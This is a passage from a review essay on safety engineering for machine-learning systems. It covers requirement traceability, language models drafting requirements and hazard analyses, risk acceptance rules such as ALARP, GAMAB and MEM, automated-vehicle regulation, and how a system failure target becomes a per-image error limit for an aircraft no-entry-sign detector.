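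Much of the traceability research in Shahbeigi and Hawkins's survey uses machine learning to manage requirements and does not help engineers trace requirements for machine learning. One proposal combines six modelling techniques and links their elements in a matrix, but does not explain why any two elements belong together. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend that each link have a *satisfaction argument*, a written reason why meeting the lower requirement achieves the higher one.

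In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly drew the "4+1" principles from existing software standards and good practice. Software safety requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. Engineers must preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down into more detailed ones. The software must satisfy the requirements. Engineers must find and reduce any hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. The "+1" is that confidence in the first four principles being met should match the software's contribution to the risk.

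For ordinary code, a reviewer can check that a requirement's intent has survived by comparing one written rule with another, but a requirement on a trained model starts as a statement about a car or a robot arm and ends as a statistic about images. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derive such a requirement for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane, using a model that detects lane markings in camera images. Their template for a requirement on the ML component specifies the context, a condition, the metric, the acceptance criterion, the number of inputs it covers, the probability of failure and the confidence. Their top requirement is that the car leaves the safe part of the road less than once in 100 million hours. From this and the dimensions of the lane and car, they derive that the estimate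 of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row.

Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the model may be wrong on at most 2.7% of images, which means an accuracy of at least 97.3%. They then set the requirement at 88.9%, which allows errors on 11.1% of images, about four times the calculated limit. They explain that they balanced the calculated figure against other safeguards in the car and the results of validation, but they do not show how.

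The calculation also looks doubtful. It assumes that errors reinforce each other from image to image by a factor of 1.05. Multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% larger than the last, reproduces the 2.7%, but from about the 76th image onwards the values exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability.

Another link loses the intent more clearly. The limit of 0.66 metres on the position error becomes a limit of "0.66 m" on the average *mean squared error* of the detected lane markings, even though squared error is measured in square metres. If the model places both markings 0.8 metres too far to the left, its mean squared error is 0.64 square metres, which meets the model's requirement, but the estimated centre of the lane is off by 0.8 metres, which violates the original limit on the car's position error.

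Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to later work, but they publish enough of the chain for a reader to check. Every requirement in the chain has a link to the one above it and a reference to a justification. The case shows why an auditor who only confirms that the links exist will miss the important errors.

### Turning clauses into data

Large projects have thousands of requirements, and standards change, so researchers have tried to put clauses into a form that software can process. To do that, they first have to decide what each clause means.

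*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 for clauses that call for explanations of an AI system's behaviour. It assigns each clause to a stage of development, grades the strength of its demand as "hard", "soft" or "gap", and derives 19 testable criteria. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis to identify errors and their causes, and describes how a triggering condition leads to an error that spreads through the system. From this, the paper derives the criterion that an explanation must contain a directed causal path from the input condition to the hazardous behaviour. A ranked list of influential features does not meet this criterion because it does not show causal direction.

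Priyadershi and colleagues name two interpretive choices that affected their results. Where a clause calls for causal evidence, they read "causal" in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's strict sense, which requires being able to say what would happen if somebody intervened. An engineer might have accepted a well-reasoned account instead. They also read a duty to identify weaknesses in a dataset as including a duty to find which triggering conditions are underrepresented in it. Under these readings, they found causal methods necessary at three of seven stages. They acknowledge that other readings would have favoured causal methods less, and that they did the scoring themselves.

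Their criteria are testable, but they apply to the type of evidence and not to its truth. Their causal model, fitted to data from a driving system, had the required directed paths but connected only three of seven kinds of image disturbance to the car's deviation from its course. A simple comparison of disturbed and undisturbed images showed an effect for all seven. A manufacturer could thus satisfy the criterion with a causal diagram that omits real causes. The criteria also place no limit on what the car may do, so they make the clause more precise without turning it into a product requirement.

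Arief and colleagues' tool VNVSPEC, which contains their wording checker, also links requirements to tests. It stores the clauses of standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 in a database, and requirements refer to them by identifier. The tool distinguishes between user needs, technical requirements with a metric and threshold, and the tests or proofs that supply evidence. It can find many links between requirements and tests by searching the code for identifiers. Engineers still have to write the links from user needs to technical requirements by hand, and the intent is most likely to be lost at this step.

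The tool comes with 116 ready-made requirements for common software packages, 82 of which cite at least one clause of a standard or handbook. Its compliance report shows which clauses a project's requirements cite. A citation means that someone judged the requirement relevant to the clause, but the software cannot check whether the requirement is strict enough to fulfil that clause. One default setting can mislead ML developers. In the release that Arief and colleagues evaluated, the adapters for two popular ML libraries record a "pass" without evaluating the acceptance criteria, unless the project supplies its own rule.

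### Language models as drafters

Since the missing steps require reading and judgement, several groups have tested whether large language models can do them. In *From Regulation to Requirements*, Nair and Anish (2026) gave GPT-5 all 972 clauses of the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act and asked it to pick out those that imply a requirement on software. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant clauses found with the share of selected clauses that were relevant; a perfect score is 1. Averaged over relevant and irrelevant clauses, GPT-5 scored 0.82 on the data protection regulation and 0.78 on the AI Act. It then drafted requirements from the clauses it had selected. Human raters gave these about 4.5 out of 5 for completeness, but only 3.74 and 3.54 for correctness.

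These scores depend on what counts as a relevant clause. Nair and Anish chose clauses that specify, grant or constrain something observable that a software system must implement, and had six requirements engineers label the texts by that definition. They left out the introductory recitals and told the model not to interpret the law. They also aimed for requirements that suit any system. That can work for a right to have personal data erased, because the regulation names the behaviour, but not for "identify hazards", where the content has to come from the particular product. In a trial with 25 practitioners, the tool's plain-language explanations made people more confident about acting on the drafted requirements, which is somewhat worrying given these correctness scores.

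*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) tested extraction from technical descriptions instead of laws. The language model recovered 43 of the 71 requirements (60.6%) in a human-written reference list. It also tended to add plausible constraints that were not in the text. To score this, the researchers had to treat their own list as complete and count anything beyond it as invented. In safety work, an invented constraint can be a useful suggestion, but it cannot be traced to a source, and an engineer who does not notice that it was invented may build it into the product.

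The most relevant test for process standards requires the model to carry out the clause. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real ISO 26262 hazard analyses, all about a car producing unintended drive force or torque. They asked nine language models to describe each hazard and supply the severity, frequency and controllability ratings that determine its ASIL, or the label "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough.

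The best F1 score for the final level, averaged so that rare levels count as much as common ones, was 0.261. Simple fixed rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible descriptions but classify risk poorly. The description scores are weaker than this conclusion suggests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models often scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but none exceeded 0.2 for the causal chain of the hazardous event. The models often left out details such as a slope or a slippery road, which affect whether the driver can react in time.

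The most dangerous mistake is to rate a case QM when the engineers gave it an ASIL, because the safety requirement is then dropped from the project. Models given three examples and a short instruction made this mistake in 14.9% of the cases that the engineers had given an ASIL. When Wu and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. Models also rate some cases too high. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h and a person was crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could easily cope and assigned ASIL B, while the model rated the situation uncontrollable and assigned ASIL D.

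Wu and colleagues had to treat the engineers' ratings as the truth. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest, so the ratings are fairly consistent, although engineers from the same tradition may make the same mistakes. The benchmark covers only one malfunction, and newer language models may well do better. For now, an engineer has to check a language model's draft of a hazard analysis line by line, with particular attention to what the driver could do.

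Using a language model also adds hazards to the process. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that performs STPA with language models, and applies the tool to itself. The resulting list includes a fabricated or misapplied safety standard, an analysis exported as if it had passed validation, and results that change between runs without the user knowing. An invented clause is especially harmful here because every requirement derived from it will have a complete trace to a source that does not exist.

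Most of these tools also need someone to specify what the product does. *ARGOS* (2026) points out that existing methods for hazard analysis with language models typically start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift". A robot that takes instructions in everyday language has no such list, since each new instruction can create a task that nobody analysed. Engineers can still apply the guide word "late" to a stop signal, but not to a task that no user has thought of yet.

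## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A test needs a limit, which process standards mostly don't set. The manufacturer usually proposes a risk acceptance criterion, and in regulated sectors an authority accepts or rejects it. Engineers have developed several rules for choosing a criterion.

| Rule | The risk is acceptable if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth | An argument about cost, usually under a fixed ceiling |
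| *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good" | The new system is at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one | A comparison, and a number only where the old system has good records |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | The system adds only a small fraction to the death rate of the safest age group | A number per person per year |
| Positive risk balance | People come to less harm with the system than without it | A comparison, usually with human drivers |
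| Fixed probabilities by severity | Each kind of failure is rarer than the limit for its severity | A number per hour of operation |

### One hazard under three rules

Suppose, using invented figures, that a factory has 100 of the robot arms with a camera above the zone, and 1,000 people work around them. The hazard is an arm striking and killing a worker. With the detector as the only safeguard, the engineers estimate a yearly risk of 20 deaths per million workers. For this factory, that means one death every 50 years on average.

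GAMAB, a rule from French railways, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The factory's older robots had no camera, and a colleague with a stop button watched the zone. According to industry records, that arrangement had a rate of 40 deaths per million workers a year. The new robot passes because its risk is half that. If the older robots had stood behind a fence, with 5 deaths per million workers a year, the same robot would fail. Because the rule compares overall risk, a manufacturer can offset a new danger in one place with an improvement in another.

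MEM, which railway engineers also use, does not require an earlier system for comparison. It starts from the death rate of children and teenagers between about 5 and 15, the lowest of any age group, taken as 2 in 10,000 per year. A new technical system may add at most 5% to this rate, assuming that a person is exposed to about 20 such systems at once. The limit is therefore 10 deaths per million people a year, which the robot exceeds. This limit is a convention, since death rates at that age are now well below 2 in 10,000 in much of Europe, and the 5% was always a choice.

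ALARP comes from British law. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. The robot's risk is well below both limits, but the company must still reduce it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. A light curtain on every robot would remove 90% of the risk. Over ten years that would prevent 0.18 deaths on average, worth £360,000 if the company values preventing a death at £2 million. At £6,000 per robot, the curtains would cost £600,000. That is hardly grossly more than the benefit, so the company has to install them, and the risk falls to 2 deaths per million. At £50,000 per robot, they would cost about 14 times the benefit, and the company could reasonably argue for leaving the risk at 20 deaths per million.

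The permitted risk is thus 40 per million under GAMAB, 10 under MEM, and either 2 or 20 under ALARP, depending on the price of a light curtain. British law sets no fixed ratio for "grossly disproportionate", so a test engineer cannot derive a limit from ALARP until someone decides whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

### Limits taken from past accidents

For cars, the usual rule is a positive risk balance, which a German government ethics commission demanded for automated driving in 2017. Werling and colleagues write it as an inequality:

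*k* · λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the number of injury events per hour of driving, and *k* is a safety factor greater than 1. The inequality must hold separately for all injuries, for severe or fatal ones, and for deaths, so a manufacturer cannot offset additional deaths with fewer slight injuries. In their illustrative statistics, a billion hours of manual driving result in 750 slight injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths. With a safety factor of 2, the automated car may cause at most 450 injuries of any kind in a billion hours, of which at most 75 may be severe or fatal and at most 5 fatal.

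Such a figure is easy to get wrong. Werling and colleagues label their example rate of 150 per billion hours "slight injuries and higher", although it counts only severe injuries and deaths. The rate for all injuries is six times as high. They also count only crashes that the automated car causes, leaving out those that another road user's misconduct made unavoidable. The human figure must leave out the same kind of crash, or the car's target will be easier to meet. The target also depends on the operating domain. Restricting the system to roads where people rarely crash reduces the hazards but also lowers the permitted rate.

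Aviation uses fixed limits, but these also began as a comparison with past performance. Regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these caused by the aeroplane's systems. They assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the permitted rate of one in ten million per hour equally between them, which gives one in a billion per hour for each. The regulators' own guidance calls the number 100 arbitrary. The advantage of a fixed limit is that every manufacturer has to use the same one, and none can choose a convenient predecessor for comparison.

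### Which human, and in which conditions?

Medical systems are often compared with a clinician and self-driving cars with a driver, and the choice of driver can decide whether a car passes. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, considered three standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on British safety principles, reports that all respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest.

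The average driver's crash rate includes crashes caused by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose all drivers together cause 100 injury crashes in 100 million kilometres, and impaired or distracted drivers account for 10% of the distance and 40% of the crashes. Careful drivers cause the other 60 crashes in 90 million kilometres, or 67 per 100 million. An automated car that causes 80 per 100 million is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how far sober and attentive people drive, so the careful driver's crash rate is an estimate.

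The strongest evidence so far compares driverless cars with the average human driver. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The department notes that this research covers only one operator and no British roads. Still, a reduction that large would also put driverless cars ahead of careful drivers, unless careful drivers' rate of serious-injury crashes is less than 15% of the average in the same places.

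The comparison must also cover similar driving conditions. BMW's first system of this kind drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where there are few pedestrians and no oncoming cars. Comparing its accident rate with the rate for all roads would make it look safe even if it drove worse than the people around it. The British draft therefore requires any comparison to use data from comparable locations and circumstances, and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

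Even when the car and human drivers are compared on similar roads, an average can hide a situation that the car handles badly. Because the car doesn't get tired, it may avoid enough night-time crashes to make up for regularly misreading a police officer's hand signals. A careful driver would handle those signals every time, so comparing the two in each situation would reveal the problem. But if the car must match people in every situation, one weakness can keep it off the road even if it would have saved lives overall. Developers can combine the two approaches by limiting the overall crash rate and separately testing situations where failure would be serious and a competent person rarely fails.

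### The "competent and careful" driver in law

The United Nations now has two parallel texts setting rules for self-driving vehicles. One is a Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Department for Transport quotes the first text as requiring, "as a general concept", safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

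The Regulation, numbered 185, is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum approved the rules in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in roughly a month. But under the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July 2026, countries have six months to object to the Regulation, which will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

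Neither text expresses the competent and careful driver standard as an error rate. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafting group's Japanese co-chair explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft technical regulation by the law firm Sidley, found no quantitative performance requirements. The draft's qualitative requirements include one that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", which no finite test could verify.

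The manufacturer therefore has to work out what the comparison means. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed amendment to the UN guidance would require manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the concept. They could model a reference driver, define good behaviour, or combine the two, and no approach is preferred in advance. Two manufacturers could thus meet the same requirement with different limits, much as two can satisfy ISO 14971 with different lists of hazards. The UN forum expects to vote on the guidance in March.

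Britain uses nearly the same wording. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make roads safer overall. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a government research page, also describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human driving. Ministers cannot authorise a vehicle under the Act until the statement takes effect. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

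The draft contains ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. The Department for Transport considered a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it for now. Small trials will not produce enough data for statistically significant conclusions, local collision records are unreliable, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise. These are good reasons not to rely on collision statistics for authorisation. They are weaker reasons not to set a number for later monitoring, since the Act already requires an annual assessment of the fleet and somebody will have to decide then what counts as falling short.

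The department also believes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This may well be true, but the draft assumes it. A car could anticipate hazards smoothly throughout an examination and still, once in 100,000 kilometres, make a perception error that no human driver would make.

The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles come closer to giving a number. The text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. An annex to the 2022 version leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, but mentions one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. That is ten times the death rate for human drivers in Werling and colleagues' traffic-jam example, so a traffic-jam system could meet the indicative figure without a positive risk balance.

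### The EU AI Act and its standard

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process and reduce the remaining risk until they judge it acceptable. Before placing a system on the market, providers must test it against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit its intended purpose. This is close to a legal duty to write testable requirements. Providers set the thresholds themselves and can't wait until they have seen the test results to do so. But the article specifies no values, so it doesn't prevent them from setting lax thresholds at the start.

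A 2026 amendment postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 9 will not apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves those to their own legislation.

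The European standards bodies are writing a standard, prEN 18228, to help providers meet these duties. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), adapts product-safety risk management to AI and extends it to fundamental rights. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists a publication date of 30 March 2027. The German comment period ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

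If the EU later cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The provider will have a documented process for choosing thresholds but will still set them itself. A single threshold for every high-risk system would make little sense, since the Act covers both exam grading and medical devices. Sector regulators could set thresholds for narrower groups of products, as aviation regulators did.

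### When one group carries the risk

A robot can meet a limit on average risk and still put a few people in serious danger. The robot with only a camera kills 20 workers per million a year on average. Suppose its model fails almost only on grey overalls, and ten of the factory's 1,000 workers wear them. Those ten then bear nearly all the risk, and each faces a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 500. That is twice the British ceiling for workers, although the average risk is one-fiftieth of the ceiling. The robot still passes GAMAB, because the records for the old robots are averages too.

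One reply is that the total number of deaths matters most. If automated cars cut a city's yearly road deaths from 100 to 60 but raise pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30, banning the cars would mean 40 more deaths a year than allowing them. Pedestrians can fairly answer that they carry an added risk so that other people can travel more safely. The reply also holds only if the city must accept the cars as they are, but the developer could often improve the pedestrian detector or keep the cars out of streets with many pedestrians.

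Another response is to keep the limit on average risk and add a limit for each group. Engineers can do this with MEM by calculating the risk for the most exposed person instead of the average one. Under Britain's draft principles, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". In the same consultation, the Department for Transport writes that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. This is stricter because it rules out every increase in a group's risk, while the principle seems to permit proportionate increases without defining "proportionate". Article 9 of the AI Act is less strict: it requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but sets no limit on the risk to them.

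Checking a separate risk limit for each group of people takes more data than checking one overall limit. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists, so a large fleet can check broad groups. Wheelchair users and children on scooters appear in far fewer crashes, and if engineers compare enough small groups, one will look worse by chance. Engineers therefore have to choose the groups before the test, starting with people the model might miss for a known reason, such as height or clothing that was rare in its training data. They can test directly whether the model detects these people, without waiting for enough injuries to compare crash rates.

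## How does a system safety target become a model error limit?

To use an agreed failure rate for an aircraft or a car, the developers of a neural network must convert it into a limit on model errors, because the rate counts crashes or failed alerts while the network gives one answer per image. ISO 21448 suggests doing this for highly automated cars but, as Werling and colleagues point out, is vague about the method. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) carries out the whole conversion for an aircraft system, from a failure rate per flight hour to a number of test images. Parts of this work by Ganesh Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, have informed the EUROCAE and SAE committees drafting the aviation guidelines on ML.

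The system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign, which marks a part of the airport they must not enter. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for the sign, and the system alerts the crew if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. The original design comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024). Their system can also brake the aircraft by itself, but Pai leaves that function out.

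### Dividing the target

The failure rate allowed for the whole system depends on how severe a failure would be. Pilots look out for no-entry signs anyway, so the alert matters only if they are distracted. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore classed its failure as minor, one class below major. A minor failure slightly reduces the safety margin or slightly increases the crew's workload. Aviation guidance permits such a failure about once in 1,000 flight hours, or 10⁻³ per hour.

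A fault tree then divides this allowance among the parts that could cause the failure. The cockpit warning system can malfunction, hardware can break, and the sign detector can send wrong information to the controller that triggers the alert. Flights last four hours on average, so the whole system may fail 4 times in 1,000 flights. The detector's share is about a tenth of that, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft passes two no-entry signs per flight on average, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states the limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft passes one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back.

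These averages become part of the requirement. At an airport where aircraft pass six signs per flight, a detector that just meets the limit would use three times its allowance.

Putting a neural network into the fault tree at all breaks with aviation practice, which leaves software errors out. Pai justifies it by the frequencies with which different images turn up in service. The network's probability of failure is the combined frequency of all the images it gets wrong:

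P(failure) = Σ Pr(*x*), summed over every input *x* that the network gets wrong

Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. A system can miss a sign even when it is switched on and in perfect working order.

### From one sign to one image

The number of images depends on the time available. At the assumed top taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers 15.4 metres per second. It travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 while braking. The detector has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for taking images. Twelve images in that time is roughly ten per second.

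Let *p* be the network's miss rate per image, the share of images showing a sign in which it fails to find one. The system misses the sign altogether if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images, because at most 5 detections then remain. Suppose that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of misses in 7 particular images and detections in the other 5 is then *p*⁷ · (1 − *p*)⁵, and there are 792 ways to choose 7 images out of 12. Adding the cases with 8 to 12 misses gives the binomial formula:

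P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124, so this is the highest tolerable miss rate. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that rate the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The network may therefore miss the sign in at most 10% of the test images that show one, which means its recall must be at least 0.9.

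The vote over 12 images turns a limit of one missed sign in 5,000 into a limit of one missed image in ten. Because of the vote, the safety target has little effect on the tolerable miss rate in this formula. If the failure counted as major and the target were 100 times stricter, the formula would still tolerate a miss rate of about 0.06. Changing the voting rule by one detection has a similar effect. Requiring 7 detections instead of 6 lowers the tolerable miss rate to about 0.08, and requiring 5 raises it to about 0.17.

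Dmitriev and colleagues had used 5 detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19. According to Pai, they calculated this with a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. It sets no upper limit on the count, so it gives some probability even to 13 misses in 12 images. They acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise. Their figures give a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per sign under the binomial formula, twice the limit. A network that only just met their requirement would therefore be too unreliable for the target, even if the images were independent.

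### The number of test images

Testers can only measure the miss rate on a sample, and the true rate may be higher. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a measured average is far from the true one. For *n* independent samples and a tolerance ε, it reads:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

The required rate of 0.1 is 0.024 below the highest tolerable rate of 0.124. Pai takes half of this gap, 0.012, as the tolerance and allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measurement is off by more. Solving for *n* gives 26,393 images. If a network misses the sign in a fraction 0.1 of them, testers can be very confident that its true miss rate is at most 0.112. At a miss rate of 0.112, the binomial formula gives about half the permitted failure probability.

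The required sample size depends heavily on choices that have little to do with aircraft safety. Using the whole gap as the tolerance would cut the sample to about 6,600 images. Pai chose the probability of 1 in 1,000 to match the order of magnitude of the safety target, but that probability describes how often a test gives a misleading result, while the target describes how often an aircraft gets no warning. Pai also notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution, and that other methods could justify a smaller sample.

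### When misses cluster

The 12 images show the same sign from the same aircraft within about 1.2 seconds. If low sun washes out the sign in the first image, it probably also does so in the other 11, and a frozen network adds no randomness that might produce a correct output on one of them.

The table below shows how much this matters, using invented figures rather than Pai's. In every row, the network misses the sign in 10% of images on average, so it meets the per-image requirement. The rows differ only in how the misses are distributed among the signs.

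| Distribution of the misses | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the limit of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| All signs equally difficult, images independent | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| Miss rate of 0.6 for 1% of signs and about 0.095 for the rest | 0.0067 | 33 times |
| For each sign, either all 12 images are misses or none are | 0.1 | 500 times |
| Exactly 7 misses for 17% of signs and none for the rest | 0.17 | About 860 times |

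The case with 1% difficult signs is the most realistic. These signs might be faded or stand against the light. The system misses such a sign 67% of the time, because a miss rate of 0.6 per image often produces 7 or more misses in 12 images. Difficult signs therefore account for about one missed sign in every 150 signs (1% of 67%, or 0.0067), and the other 99% of signs add almost nothing. With the average miss rate still at 0.1, the detector would meet its limit only if difficult signs made up no more than about 1 in 4,500.

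The last row shows the worst possible arrangement of misses. At the other extreme, a network that spread its misses evenly, with one or two per sign, would never miss a sign. An average miss rate of 0.1 is compatible with any failure probability from zero to 17%. To guarantee the target for any arrangement, the per-image limit would have to be about 1 miss in 8,600 images.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, measured this kind of dependence on road signs. They took series of ten images in which a car approaches a sign, and added disturbances such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. Their network misread 7.89% of the single images. A majority vote over all ten images roughly halved the error rate, to 3.69% of the series. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have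 been wrong for less than 0.06% of the series by the binomial calculation, a reduction of more than a hundredfold, even if all the wrong answers had agreed with one another.

Groß and colleagues built in some of this dependence by keeping most of the disturbances the same throughout a series. That seems fair, since a dirty lens also stays dirty while a car approaches a real sign. They also found that a system becomes far too confident if it multiplies the error probabilities of successive images as if they were independent. Their alternative learns from whole series how often the vote is wrong, using features such as the share of earlier images that agree with the current result. For about two thirds of the cases, it could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. This is much higher than the figure from the binomial formula, but it comes from series of images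 and does not assume that their errors are independent.

### Independence as a definition

Pai accepts that successive images depend on each other, but argues that independence is assumed only to define the requirements and that engineers must then verify the detector on real image sequences, which contain this dependence. Pai adds that random behaviour lies between a perfect detector and one that always fails. On this view, the requirements meet the safety target by construction and describe the worst tolerable case.

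Requiring dependent data partly solves the problem. Pai's ten requirements include the original limit of one missed sign in 5,000 as well as the limits per image. A test that counts missed signs over whole sequences would show that the detector with 1% difficult signs exceeds the original limit. If the 26,393 images came as about 2,200 sequences of 12, that detector would miss about 15 signs, while a detector at the limit would miss fewer than one on average.

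But Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, and engineers who follow it closely would take one image from each of 26,393 encounters. That test would measure the average miss rate very accurately, but the average is 0.1 in every row of the table, so the test could not distinguish the safe detector from the dangerous ones.

Testing by sign also requires most of the testing that the derivation seemed to make unnecessary. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most one sign in 5,000, testers need about 15,000 encounters without a missed sign, or 180,000 images. That test supports the safety target directly, so the argument no longer depends on the limit of 0.1 per image.

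The claim about the worst tolerable case is wrong, because equally difficult signs with independent images are the best case of this kind. If some signs are harder than others and the average miss rate is near 0.1, the true failure probability is always higher than the formula's. The figure of 0.124 is still useful for rejecting networks. A network with a higher miss rate will almost certainly exceed the per-sign limit too, so developers can reject it after a quick test on single images. A network with a lower miss rate still needs the more demanding test.

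One of the ten requirements looks as if it might catch clustered misses, but it does not specify whether its limit applies to each sign or to the average over all signs. It limits the "tolerable miss ratio", the share of a sign's 12 images in which the network misses it, to 0.187, which Pai obtains by adding one standard deviation to the expected share. If the limit applies to each sign, three misses in 12 exceed it. A network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would have three or more for 11% of signs, so a network that satisfies the other requirements will regularly break this one. If the limit applies to the average, it is looser than the limit of 0.1 and adds nothing. Two testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same data.

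Pai's formula also assumes that the miss rate is the same in all 12 images, although the sign looks larger as the aircraft approaches. This simplification is harmless because, if the images are independent and the average miss rate stays the same, unequal miss rates make 7 misses less likely.

### False alarms

The derivation covers only taxiing with a no-entry sign present, and Pai assumes that nothing else in view looks like one, so the calculation leaves out false alerts. Pai's fault tree treats a false alert and a missing alert as two forms of the same malfunction. The allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ should therefore cover both, but the derivation assigns all of it to missed signs. Pai concedes that this makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be" and plans to extend the model to wrong detections.

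Without false alarms, there is also no reason to require as many as 6 detections. If one detection were enough, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the limit.

Suppose a network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of the images without one. If a single detection triggers the alert, 46% of all groups of 12 such images will produce a false alert. If the alert requires 6 detections and the images are independent, only about 1 group in 90,000 will. But at ten images per second, ten minutes of taxiing contain 500 groups, so the crew would still get a false alert in about one taxi operation in 180. That is far more frequent than the allowed rate of missed signs, which is one in 5,000. An aircraft passes a no-entry sign only occasionally, and false alerts can occur during the rest of its time on the ground. The errors are also not independent in practice, since a billboard that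 resembles the sign in one image will resemble it in the next.

### From perception errors to collisions

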